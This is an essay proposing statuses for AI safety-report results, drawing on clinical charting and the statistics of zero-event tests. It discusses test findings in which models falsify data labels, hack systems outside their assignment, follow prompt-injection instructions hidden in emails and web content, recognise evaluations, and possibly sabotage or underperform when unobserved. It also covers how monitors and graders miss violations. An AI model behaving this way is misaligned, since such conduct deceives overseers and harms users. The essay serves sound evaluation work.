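Good codes do not help much if people record findings carelessly. Some hospitals use charting by exception, in which nurses write notes only about abnormal findings or important changes. This saves time, and it can work if the chart lists each check and the nurse signs to confirm a normal result. Without such a list, an empty page could mean the patient was well or nobody checked.

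In the US appeal case *Lama v. Borras* (1994), a man in Puerto Rico had two back operations in 1986 and developed a spinal infection after the second. Nurses noted a very bloody bandage two days after that operation, and the patient then had pain around the wound. Nurses kept no fuller record of the following days because the hospital had told them to chart by exception, although a local regulation required descriptive notes on every shift. Doctors diagnosed the infection on the sixth day.

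A jury awarded $600,000 against the surgeon and the hospital, and the appeals court upheld the award. The court accepted that regular notes might have alerted a doctor to the infection sooner, and the hospital could not use its missing notes as evidence that the patient had been fine. The court did not rule that charting by exception is always negligent, and this hospital was in a weaker position than many others because it had breached the local regulation.

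An AI developer charts by exception when it publishes only the bad behaviors that an audit found. A reader who doesn't see sabotage listed can't tell whether the auditors looked for it. The developer can solve this by publishing every behavior the auditors checked for, with a result for each.

The opposite problem is a record full of negatives that nobody checked. Electronic records make this easy, because a doctor can insert a block of normal findings with one click. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits and record the conversations. The researchers then compared the observations and recordings with what the doctors wrote.

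| | Body systems in the doctors' notes | Confirmed by observers or recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 1,961 | 755 (38.5%) |
| Physical examination | 1,429 | 760 (53.2%) |

In a typical visit, the notes listed questions about 14 body systems, such as the heart or the digestive system, but the recordings confirmed only five. Some of the other entries may have been true, since a doctor can learn about symptoms from an earlier chart or notice something at a glance. The study included only nine trainees, so the exact percentages may not apply to other doctors. But the gap is large, and US payment rules at the time gave hospitals a reason to produce long notes.

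AI developers could have the same problem if regulators or customers demanded an entry for every danger. The easiest way to comply would be a template that says "no significant concerns" until someone changes it. Every field should therefore start blank, and nobody should be able to enter a negative finding without linking it to the records of a particular test. An auditor can then pick a few entries and check that the tests took place, much as Berdahl's observers did.

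### Eight statuses for model reports

The list below adapts these clinical schemes to AI. It is a new proposal, not an established standard. A developer would choose one status for each danger in each model version, with separate entries for tests with safeguards on and off. All the examples are invented.

| Status | Clinical model | What must accompany it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not considered | FHIR "not asked" | The list on which the danger appears, and the date the developer noticed the gap | "Election manipulation: on a public list of AI risks, but not part of our planning for this release." |
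| Not applicable | FHIR "not applicable" | The fact about the model that rules the danger out | "Voice cloning: the model cannot produce audio." |
| Not assessed | "NOT DONE" in trial data; registry code 98 | The reason, and the date of any planned test | "Chemical weapons: no test, because we had no chemists available. Planned for March." |
| Assessed on another model only | Separate cancer stages before and after treatment | The exact model tested, its result and the known differences | "Hacking: the larger model solved 12 of 100 tasks. We did not test this smaller version." |
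| Assessed, inconclusive | BI-RADS 0 | The reason, the next step and a due date | "Sabotage: 80 of 200 runs crashed. We will repeat the test by January 15." |
| Assessed, negative within a stated limit | pN0 (0/10); "no known drug allergy" | The number of cases found and examined, the test conditions and the detection limit | "Disabling a monitor: 0 of 500 runs, safeguards off. We would probably have seen a rate above 0.6%." |
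| Assessed, danger found | pN1 (2/11) | The result, its severity and the developer's response | "Hacking: the model completed 14 of 20 simulated attacks. We have restricted access." |
| Assessed, result withheld | FHIR "masked" and "withheld" | The reason, and the name of an outside body that has seen the result | "Nerve agents: tested. We withheld the score for security reasons and gave it to a government institute." |

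A developer can mark a danger "not considered" if it missed the danger during testing and found it afterward on someone else's list. This status marks the omission as an oversight. A developer that knew about the danger and decided not to test for it should write "not assessed" and give its reasons.

An AI developer would need a firm reason to mark a risk "not applicable", but some may be tempted to use the label for risks they merely consider unlikely. Cancer staging, for example, has a firm reason for a similar shortcut. If abnormal cells have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, UICC lets doctors assume that the lymph nodes are clear without examining them, because such growths don't spread there. For an AI model, the lack of audio output is a fairly convincing reason to rule out voice cloning, but the belief that the model is too weak to help with weapons is a prediction that someone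 should test.

The status for results from another model is based on how doctors record cancer stages. If a patient has chemotherapy before surgery, the stage afterwards gets the prefix "y". UICC advises doctors to report it separately because the stages before and after treatment are not comparable. The earlier stage stays in the record but isn't used in place of the later one. Further training can similarly change an AI model, so results from before that training get their own status.

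"Inconclusive" covers tests that ran but did not settle the question, because something went wrong or the test was too weak. A developer unsure whether a result is negative or inconclusive should choose "inconclusive". Cancer doctors do the reverse with a suspicious spot on the liver, but they will usually see the patient again, whereas a customer who reads "negative" in a model report may deploy the model the same day.

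"Result withheld" is the status developers are least likely to use voluntarily, because a developer with a bad result can write "not assessed" instead. The statuses cannot prevent this lie, but they give an auditor a definite statement, rather than an omission, to compare with the company's test records.

A danger often needs more than one test, and the results may differ. If any sound test finds the danger, the overall status should be "danger found", with the other results listed below it. If the developer has tested only part of a danger, it should split the entry into the tested and untested parts. When a status changes, the old one should remain visible with its date.

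An outside reader can apply only some of these statuses. In the earlier coverage table, the cell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and chemical weapons becomes "not assessed". The cells for DeepSeek's R1 and for Llama 4 and biological weapons have to stay blank. Meta mentioned tests for Llama 4, but an outsider can't tell whether the results were negative, inconclusive or worrying. The reader can ask the company which status applies.

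### Would three statuses be enough?

Eight statuses are a lot to learn, and some medical schemes use only three. When Japanese surgeons operate on pancreatic cancer, they may wash the abdomen with fluid and check the fluid for cancer cells. The *Japanese classification of pancreatic carcinoma by the Japan Pancreas Society* codes this test as CYX ("not performed"), CY0 ("negative") or CY1 ("positive"). These codes are quick to learn, and two people who read the same record will nearly always choose the same one.

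More complicated schemes lead to more mistakes. Gress complains that some registries still submit staging entries in the wrong format eight years after the AJCC specified the right one. A single wrong definition can also distort data for years. From 1998 to 2011, US registrars followed a wrong definition of a lymph node biopsy used in breast cancer. An analysis of the data suggested that 28% to 29% of patients were having more extensive armpit surgery without the biopsy first. Doctors questioned the finding at a national conference, and in 2012 the database's managers acknowledged that the instructions had been wrong, according to Gress.

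Three statuses suit the Japanese test because it is a single procedure on a single patient. AI developers can end up without a clear answer in many more ways. If the only choices were "not tested", "negative" and "positive", a developer would probably be tempted to write "negative" when it had tested a similar model instead, or when its test had partly failed without finding anything.

A reasonable rule is to keep two statuses separate if readers would respond to them differently. The FDA's division of BI-RADS 0 fits this rule because the two groups of patients need different follow-up. Most of the eight AI statuses fit it too. A customer who sees "not assessed" can ask for a test, and one who sees "inconclusive" can wait for the repeat. With "result withheld", they have an outside body to contact, and with "assessed on another model only", they can look into how the two models differ. The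 case for a separate "not considered" status is the weakest, since a customer would ask for a test whether they saw that or "not assessed". It is mainly useful to regulators and researchers who want to know how well a company looks for new dangers, and a small developer could reasonably merge the two.

Developers can also offer both levels of detail. FHIR does this by placing "not asked" and "temporarily unknown" under a broader code, "unknown". A model report could have a three-way summary on its first page and the full statuses in a later table. The summary would keep "negative" and "danger found" and group the other six statuses under "no result available".

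Suppose a report covers ten dangers. The developer found one of them and has negative results for three. It did not assess two, tested two only on another model, had one inconclusive result and withheld one. The summary would show one danger found, three negative and six with no result available. If the developer had followed the Western Australian rule and counted every gap as a negative, the summary would have shown nine negatives from the same tests.

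## Deciding when a test result counts as negative

Before a developer marks a danger "assessed, negative within a stated limit", it has to work out the limit and whether its test could have found the danger. Medical researchers have often skipped both steps. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, complained that their colleagues kept reading "not significant" as "no effect".

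A trial that finds no significant difference between two treatments has usually only failed to show a difference, often because it had too few patients. Researchers often call such a trial "negative", even though the term suggests that the treatments work equally well.

One of Altman and Bland's examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with injections that stop swollen veins from bleeding. It had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if the treatments differed by an amount that mattered to patients. The researchers concluded that the two were equally effective, but their data were consistent with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

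Such mistakes can delay the use of a good treatment. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had a significant result, but the 24 trials combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors took a long time to recognize how well the main drug, streptokinase, worked.

Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that there is "no evidence" of a danger to ask first whether there are any data. If there are, the next question is how large the danger could still be, given those data. A coverage table helps answer the first question, and the second requires some arithmetic.

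### What zero events can rule out

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent test runs, the chance that it never misbehaves is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time would complete 20 runs without misbehaving about 12% of the time, so 20 clean runs cannot rule out a rate of 10%.

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the developer sets the chance of a clean result to 5% and solves for p:

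(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At any higher rate, the developer would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this simpler version the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and suggested using it for more than 30 patients.

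| Runs without an event | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The same number is the test's detection limit, the lowest rate the test had a good chance of finding. A test with 500 runs has a 95% chance of catching a behavior that occurs in 0.6% of runs. A developer can therefore calculate the limit before testing and decide whether the test is worth running. For 99% confidence, the calculation uses 4.6 instead of 3.

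A result from GPT-6 Astra shows how easily a small test can miss something. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research gave the model a simulated research task 10,000 times and found that it falsified data labels in 17 runs. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, as it did with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing nothing. (Sol falsified labels in 36 of its 100 runs, so 100 were plenty for that model.)

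The formula also assumes that the grader notices every case. If the grader catches only a share r of them, the upper limit rises to about 3/(n × r). With 500 clean runs and a grader that misses half the cases, the limit is 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

### Counting independent trials in the "dots" tests

It is not always obvious what n is. In September 2026 OpenAI tested its "dots", the always-on agents that run on Astra. Because dots read their users' email, an attacker could email one instructions to reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to write these emails. In each of 100 rollouts, or simulated sessions, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks. No attack succeeded.

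If a test finds zero events in 100 rollouts, the upper limit on the event rate is about 3%. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives a similar example, in which a hospital moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to beds without heart monitors and has no cardiac arrests among the first 100. Those 100 patients would not be enough to conclude that the risk was zero.

The dots received 16,600 attack emails in total. Using n = 16,600 would lower the limit to 0.018% per email, but emails in the same rollout are not independent trials. They reached the same dot in the same situation, and a dot that has just spotted one suspicious message may check the next more carefully. Suppose a dot has a weakness in 3% of situations that lets almost any attack through, and resists every attack in the rest. A test with 100 rollouts would miss the weakness about 5% of the time,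 and sending ten times as many emails in each rollout would not help.

Survey statisticians have a formula for partly correlated trials. If trials come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then N trials give roughly as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation within a rollout | Equivalent independent emails | Upper limit per email |
|---|---|---|
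| 0 | 16,600 | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 6,300 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 950 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Every attack had the same outcome, so nobody can estimate the correlation from these results. The safest summary is "up to about 3% of rollouts". If a million people used dots and each dot faced a similar set of attacks, the test could not rule out 30,000 failures, though the true number may well be far lower.

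The same reasoning applies to another of OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email based on the dot's reactions. GPT-Red made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 chains, about 26 per chain, and none succeeded. Each attempt went to a dot that had not seen the earlier ones, so the dot could not become warier. But each email was a revision of the one before, so a chain built on a bad idea may fail 26 times for the same reason. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit would be 0.11% per attempt. Counting each chain as one trial gives an upper limit of 3% again. This figure is more useful because real attackers can also keep trying.

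Even 100 may be too generous, because GPT-Red wrote all the attacks and may have blind spots. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked users for confirmation. OpenAI changed its policies and retested some of the scenarios. It says it is still working on known vulnerabilities, which usually take a lot of preparation to exploit, along with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

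Some of the other tests of dots were much smaller. OpenAI gives a misalignment rate of "0.00%" for a test with misleading notifications, but the test had only 151 tasks, which is too few to justify two decimal places. The true rate could be as high as 2%. Dots also behaved correctly in all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed their permissions partway through a task, but with so few cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%.

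### Testing a rate against a threshold

A developer often needs a yes-or-no answer to a question such as whether a model disables its monitor in fewer than 1% of runs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), treat this as a statistical test. A run counts as a "success" if the model shows the dangerous ability or behavior. The developer starts by assuming that the true success rate is at the threshold (here, 1%), and drops that assumption only if a model with that rate would be unlikely to have as few successes as the developer observed.

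For a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, the developer needs the smallest number of runs n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05, which is 299 runs, all without a success. The test rarely passes a model above the threshold, but it also fails many models below it. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% passes only about 22% of the time.

A larger test can allow a few successes. With 1,950 runs, the developer can accept up to 12 successes and still keep the risk of error below 5%.

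| True rate | Chance of passing: 299 runs, no successes | Chance of passing: 1,950 runs, up to 12 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 81% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

A model that fails such a test may still be below the threshold. One success in 299 runs is compatible with a true rate of 0.02% or 1.5%, so the result is inconclusive.

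The developer has to fix the number of runs and the permitted number of successes in advance. If the developer could throw away a failed test and start again, a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would have about a 14% chance of passing within three attempts.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, which lets the developer check the results after every run without raising the risk of error. In a version of the 1,950-run test, each clean run could add one point and each success could subtract 138. The developer would stop at 553 points and conclude that the rate is below 1%, or stop at −320 points without drawing that conclusion.

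A model that never misbehaves would finish the test after 553 runs instead of 1,950. Occasional misbehavior makes the test longer, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% would need about 1,260 runs on average, a third fewer than the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. This could matter a great deal when each run takes hours or needs a human grader.

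A report that covers many dangers needs stricter tests. If a developer tests for 20 dangers and the model is exactly at the threshold for all of them, the chance of at least one false "negative" is 64%. One solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of error by the number of dangers, which lowers it from 5% to 0.25% for each. The number of clean runs needed to rule out a rate of 1% then rises from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a less strict correction based on Simes's method, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest. The correction matters most if the developer claims that its model is free of all 20 dangers. A customer who cares about only one of them can use the ordinary 5% limit.

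Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, meaning the tests had too few runs to support the claim. This conclusion depends on the thresholds they used, which they inferred from the accompanying policy claims. A developer could avoid disputes over the threshold by stating it before the test.

### Whether the test could have found the danger

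Many clean runs are little evidence of safety if the test doesn't work. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline that experts from Europe, Japan and the US wrote together, defines "assay sensitivity" as a drug trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

If a new painkiller does no better than a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it does. Researchers can find out which by adding a positive control, a third group of patients who take a drug known to work, such as ibuprofen. If ibuprofen beats the placebo and the new drug does not, the new drug is probably ineffective. If ibuprofen does not beat the placebo either, something is wrong with the trial, and the researchers have learned very little about the new drug.

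The guideline applies the same logic to side effects. If patients on a drug and patients on a placebo have the same number of headaches, this is reassuring only if the trial would have detected extra headaches. To show that it would, researchers should ordinarily include a drug that does cause the side effect. In some cases they can instead point to earlier trials with the same design that reliably detected it. Earlier trials are weaker evidence for conditions such as depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, where even drugs that work often fail to beat a placebo.

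According to the FDA guideline, incentives also matter. A company that hopes to show a difference has a strong reason to run its trial well, because most mistakes make differences harder to see. That reason is weaker when the company hopes to find no difference. AI developers usually have this weaker incentive when they test for dangers, since a badly run test is more likely to produce the result they want.

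### Positive controls for AI tests

A positive control for an AI test is a model or setup that should produce a positive result, such as an older model known to misbehave. In one of OpenAI's tests, models worked on extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by breaking into nearby systems outside the assignment. Sol attacked those systems in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, an agent that was supposed to be browsing could find a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests for private information. Sol followed them 52% of the time. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

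Sol's results show that both tests could bring out bad behavior, which makes Astra's zeros much more informative. They don't show that the tests would catch every model that behaves badly. A trap that works on Sol may be too obvious for a more capable model, or may miss the way that model goes wrong. OpenAI warns that the hacking test covers only two planted systems. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets. A report of a negative result should therefore name the situation the developer tested.

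Theorists are trying to work out when results on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski find that when tests are spread over several environments, the number needed depends on how much the environments differ. Astra's results suggest that two hacking simulations can differ a lot.

If no suitable older model exists, developers can instead tell the model to misbehave and check whether the grader notices. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted systems, a monitor that could see the model's reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. For tests of ability, developers can ask human experts to attempt the tasks to see whether anyone can solve them. They can also submit a known correct answer to check that the grader accepts it.

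OpenAI's account of the attack emails mentions no positive control, so it is hard to know why the dots resisted them all. A separate evaluation gives some indirect evidence that GPT-Red is a capable attacker. In it, about 3.8% of attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against Sol and about 0.2% against Astra. If the attack emails had been independent and as effective as the attacks on Astra, about 35 of the 16,600 would have worked. Perhaps dots are better protected than Astra was in that evaluation, or the emails were weaker attacks. OpenAI could have learned more by sending the same emails to an agent that runs on Sol.

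### Weak elicitation

A low score may only mean that the testers did too little to bring out the model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but the result doesn't show how much more it could do. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on similar questions, but real attackers don't choose their tasks from a question set and may get better results. OpenAI also calls its evaluations a lower bound, because more prompting, extra training or longer runs could bring out more ability.

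Refusals are a common reason for low scores. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge that would help someone create a biological threat. The threshold is 80%, based on the answers of human experts. Astra scored 63.3%, equivalent to 38 correct answers. But it declined to fully answer many questions, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 answers.

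So Astra declined about 16 questions. Without those, it answered 38 of 44 correctly, or 86%. The same test can therefore put the model well below the threshold or above it, depending on how the developer treats refusals. OpenAI relied on the highest figure, which is the cautious choice for a dangerous ability. A report that gave only the 63.3% would have presented refusals as a lack of knowledge.

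Some results are still close to the threshold after this adjustment. On ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about laboratory procedures, Astra scored 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, below the threshold of 54%. With so few questions, the upper end of the margin of error is between 53% and 55%, depending on the formula. The threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from the scores of only 19 scientists. A careful developer would call this result inconclusive.

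Testing several versions of a model also helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests of multiple versions from different points in training, some without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some versions did better in biology and others in hacking, so Anthropic considered every version's scores in its final assessment.

### Saturated and faulty tests

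Developers often retire saturated tests, on which recent models all score close to the top. Saturation is a particular problem for "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below a capability threshold but a high score does not show that the model is above it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set for ruling out that ability.

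Although the benchmark results alone were inconclusive, Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold. It relied mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace such a researcher. They may well have been right, but this evidence is expert judgment, and a report should label it as such. Anthropic acknowledged that the assessment was difficult and subjective. It also wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the evaluation organization METR later reviewed.

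A test can also be too hard. If no existing model can do any of the tasks, a score of zero gives little information about how close a model is to a dangerous level. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of such testing, recommends dividing effort between tests near the level of the best current models and tests for more severe dangers. The easier tests track steady progress, and the harder ones limit how long a sudden jump could go unnoticed.

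Some tests don't work. The protein-binding test that OpenAI has retired is an example, because Astra's score was suspiciously low. Each problem had five proteins and one correct answer, so random guessing would score about 20%. Sol scored 7.6%. Astra scored 0.0%, and so did a version of Astra without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

Bad luck cannot explain the zero. Even with just one problem for each of the 43 target proteins in the data, a random guesser would get them all wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts. Astra's knowledge of proteins is also unlikely to be weaker than Sol's, since Astra scored 0.40 to Sol's 0.30 on a new test about the effects of mutations. Astra may often have chosen several proteins or none because it lacked the information that exactly one was correct. OpenAI describes a flaw in the test but does not explain the zero.

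OpenAI correctly reported that Astra scored below the 30% threshold. But Astra also did worse than random guessing, so it probably did not have a fair test, and the right status is "inconclusive". OpenAI's overall conclusion about biology does not depend on this result, because it relied on the company's four current tests.

Faulty grading can also make test results inaccurate. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding security holes in software, could not reliably trace an attack to its cause, which limited the accuracy of the scores. OpenAI added an AI agent to analyze each attempt and reported the improvement to the test's maintainers.

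Checking results by hand can introduce bias. In each of two tests of dots, the grading system flagged one run as a possible violation, and a manual review found that both were false alarms. If reviewers read only the flagged runs, they will correct false alarms but never find missed violations, so the results will look cleaner than they should. Reviewers should read a random sample of the unflagged runs as well as the flagged ones.

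### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make even a well-built test hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another version two days later. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote and Anthropic published, Apollo found no instances of "egregious misalignment" in preliminary tests, but the model frequently remarked that it was being evaluated.

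Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of the model's alignment because it concluded that it could not learn much without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a lot of time. According to the summary, the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Apollo could truthfully have published only the sentence about finding no egregious misalignment, but many readers would have taken it for a negative result. The right status is "inconclusive" rather than "negative", and "not assessed" would also be wrong because Apollo did run tests.

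Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would probably pass too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and that an aligned model passes a certain test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 0.6%. But if a misaligned model usually recognizes the test and behaves well, it might pass 90% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 9%.

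The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no instances of sabotage of AI safety research on its set of tasks. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. Yet when the institute showed it a simulated conversation and a real one and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either of the earlier models.

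The institute also noted that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it is confident that nobody would catch it, and that the tests covered few scenarios and no other routes to harm. The institute stated its clean result carefully, but the summary in Anthropic's report does not give the number of runs, so a reader cannot calculate a detection limit.

Developers can partly correct for evaluation awareness by separately analyzing runs where the model showed no sign of it. OpenAI did this in a simulation of its employees' coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol overall, and 57% fewer when neither model showed signs of awareness. The improvement therefore does not seem to come from runs where Astra openly recognized a test. This method cannot remove runs where a model recognized the test without showing it.

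Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK institute's hacking simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are simulated, the attacks are weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. The institute is running further experiments to find out whether this is the case.

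In tests of ability, a model might also underperform on purpose, so a low score could understate what it can do.

### A procedure for sorting results

To choose between "danger found", "inconclusive" and "negative", a developer needs to decide before the test what rate or score would count as dangerous. For very severe behavior, a single case may be enough.

1. **Check apparent successes.** Read the runs and rule out false alarms and leaked answers. If the confirmed results reach the dangerous level, the status is "danger found".
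2. **Calculate the upper limit.** Count only independent trials. If the limit is above the dangerous level, the result is "inconclusive".
3. **Look for a positive control.** This could be another model, a human expert or a strong record from earlier uses of the same test. If nothing shows that the test could have found the danger, the result is "inconclusive".
4. **Look for anything that could have hidden the danger.** Examples are refusals, crashes, poor tools and evaluation awareness. If the developer cannot show that they made little difference, the result is "inconclusive".
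5. **Otherwise, the result is "negative within a stated limit".** Report the limit and the test conditions with it.

The status can depend heavily on which level is chosen as dangerous at the start. Apollo found that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, which gives an upper limit of about 0.25%. If the dangerous level is 1%, the result passes the second step, and Sol's 36 cases in 100 runs provide a positive control. The result fails the fourth step, because Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo does not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The status is therefore "inconclusive". But if the developer had considered even one case of falsified research data unacceptable, the status would be "danger found".

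The tests with attack emails would pass the second step only if the developer had set the dangerous level at 3% of rollouts or higher. Even then, they would probably fail the third step, unless OpenAI could show that similar emails had fooled a comparable agent. In any case, human testers found weaknesses in dots that the automated attacks missed, so the overall status for this danger is "danger found", and the two automated tests are listed below it as inconclusive.

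## Using one model's results for another model

Even a sound negative result applies only to the model tested. Companies release many more models than they test in full, so they often rely on proxy results, which are results from one model or setting used as evidence about another. If a proxy result is a developer's only evidence about a danger, the right status is "assessed on another model only".

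How useful one model's result is for judging another depends heavily on which model is more capable. If a weaker model can help someone make a biological weapon, a stronger one almost certainly can too, so a finding of danger in the weaker model carries over. A negative result for the stronger model also applies to the weaker one, which is unlikely to succeed where the stronger one failed. Using a weaker model's negative result to clear a stronger one is much riskier, and is reasonable only if the weaker model fell so far short of the dangerous level that the difference between the two hardly matters.

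Developers commonly give three reasons for not testing a model they release:

| Reason | What must be true | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| It is the same model with more computing time | The tests already allowed for the extra computing, or the scores were too low for it to matter | A clearly higher score with the extra computing on a test near its threshold |
| It is less capable than a model already cleared | It is weaker at the dangerous task itself, and its safeguards are at least as strong | An equal or higher score on a relevant test, or looser safeguards |
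| It is a small update | The change did not affect the ability or behavior in question | A clear difference between the two versions on the same test |

### The same model with more computing time

OpenAI's "Pro" models work through a problem several times in parallel and produce one answer from the results. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 40% of the time. This helps the user only if the system can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easier for a hacking tool that either works or doesn't than for advice about a laboratory procedure.

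Some tests already account for the advantage a Pro version could gain by choosing among several attempts. In OpenAI's hacking challenges, a model gets credit if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, so a Pro version that chose perfectly among 12 attempts would score no higher. Tests that score a single answer to each question account for much less of this advantage.

OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), the company reported that o3-pro beat o3 on a reliability test that requires a model to answer the same question correctly four times in a row. OpenAI describes o3-pro as using "more compute to think harder" and charges ten times as much for its input as for o3's. But the company published no separate safety report for o3-pro and referred readers to the o3 report, saying that both used the same underlying model.

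In that report, OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. (High is the level below Critical. In biology, it means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.) OpenAI was therefore using a weaker system's negative results to clear a stronger one.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that a system card should cover more than the underlying model. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, "they should just say that". OpenAI could have done so in one sentence, without running more tests.

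In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI called the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro version and said it had therefore not rerun its safety evaluations on the Pro version, except in biology. Testing both versions in biology was sensible, because a small gain matters most when a model is close to a threshold, as gpt-5-thinking was. OpenAI also applied its High safeguards in biology to both versions.

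On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two critics soon wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without any safety evaluations, and had done the same with GPT-5.2 Pro. They had noticed the problem after they ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake and it scored surprisingly high.

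After readers pointed them to OpenAI's earlier statements, the critics corrected part of their post. They acknowledged that others had raised the issue before and that Pro was probably the ordinary model with extra computing power. They still recommended that independent researchers test such models soon after release.

The correction makes the omission less alarming, but outsiders still could not tell whether OpenAI had repeated its biological tests on GPT-5.4 Pro, as it had for GPT-5. A coverage table should leave GPT-5.4 Pro's cells for those tests blank.

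Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) stated the rule outright. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. It gave some results for both:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | Below the expert level of 80%, excluding refusals | 81.67% |
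| Biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Hacking challenges | Saturated | Not run, because GPT-5.5 had saturated the test |
| Attacks on web applications | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models |

On the laboratory test, Pro passed the expert level, which the ordinary model missed. If the test had the same 60 questions that OpenAI later used for Astra, Pro got 49 right, one more than it needed to match the experts. A margin of one question could easily be luck, which is why one model's result is weak evidence about another model when the score is near a threshold.

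On the biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 Thinking by only 1.35 percentage points, while GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by almost seven. The extra computing used by Pro therefore made about five times as much difference as the new model did.

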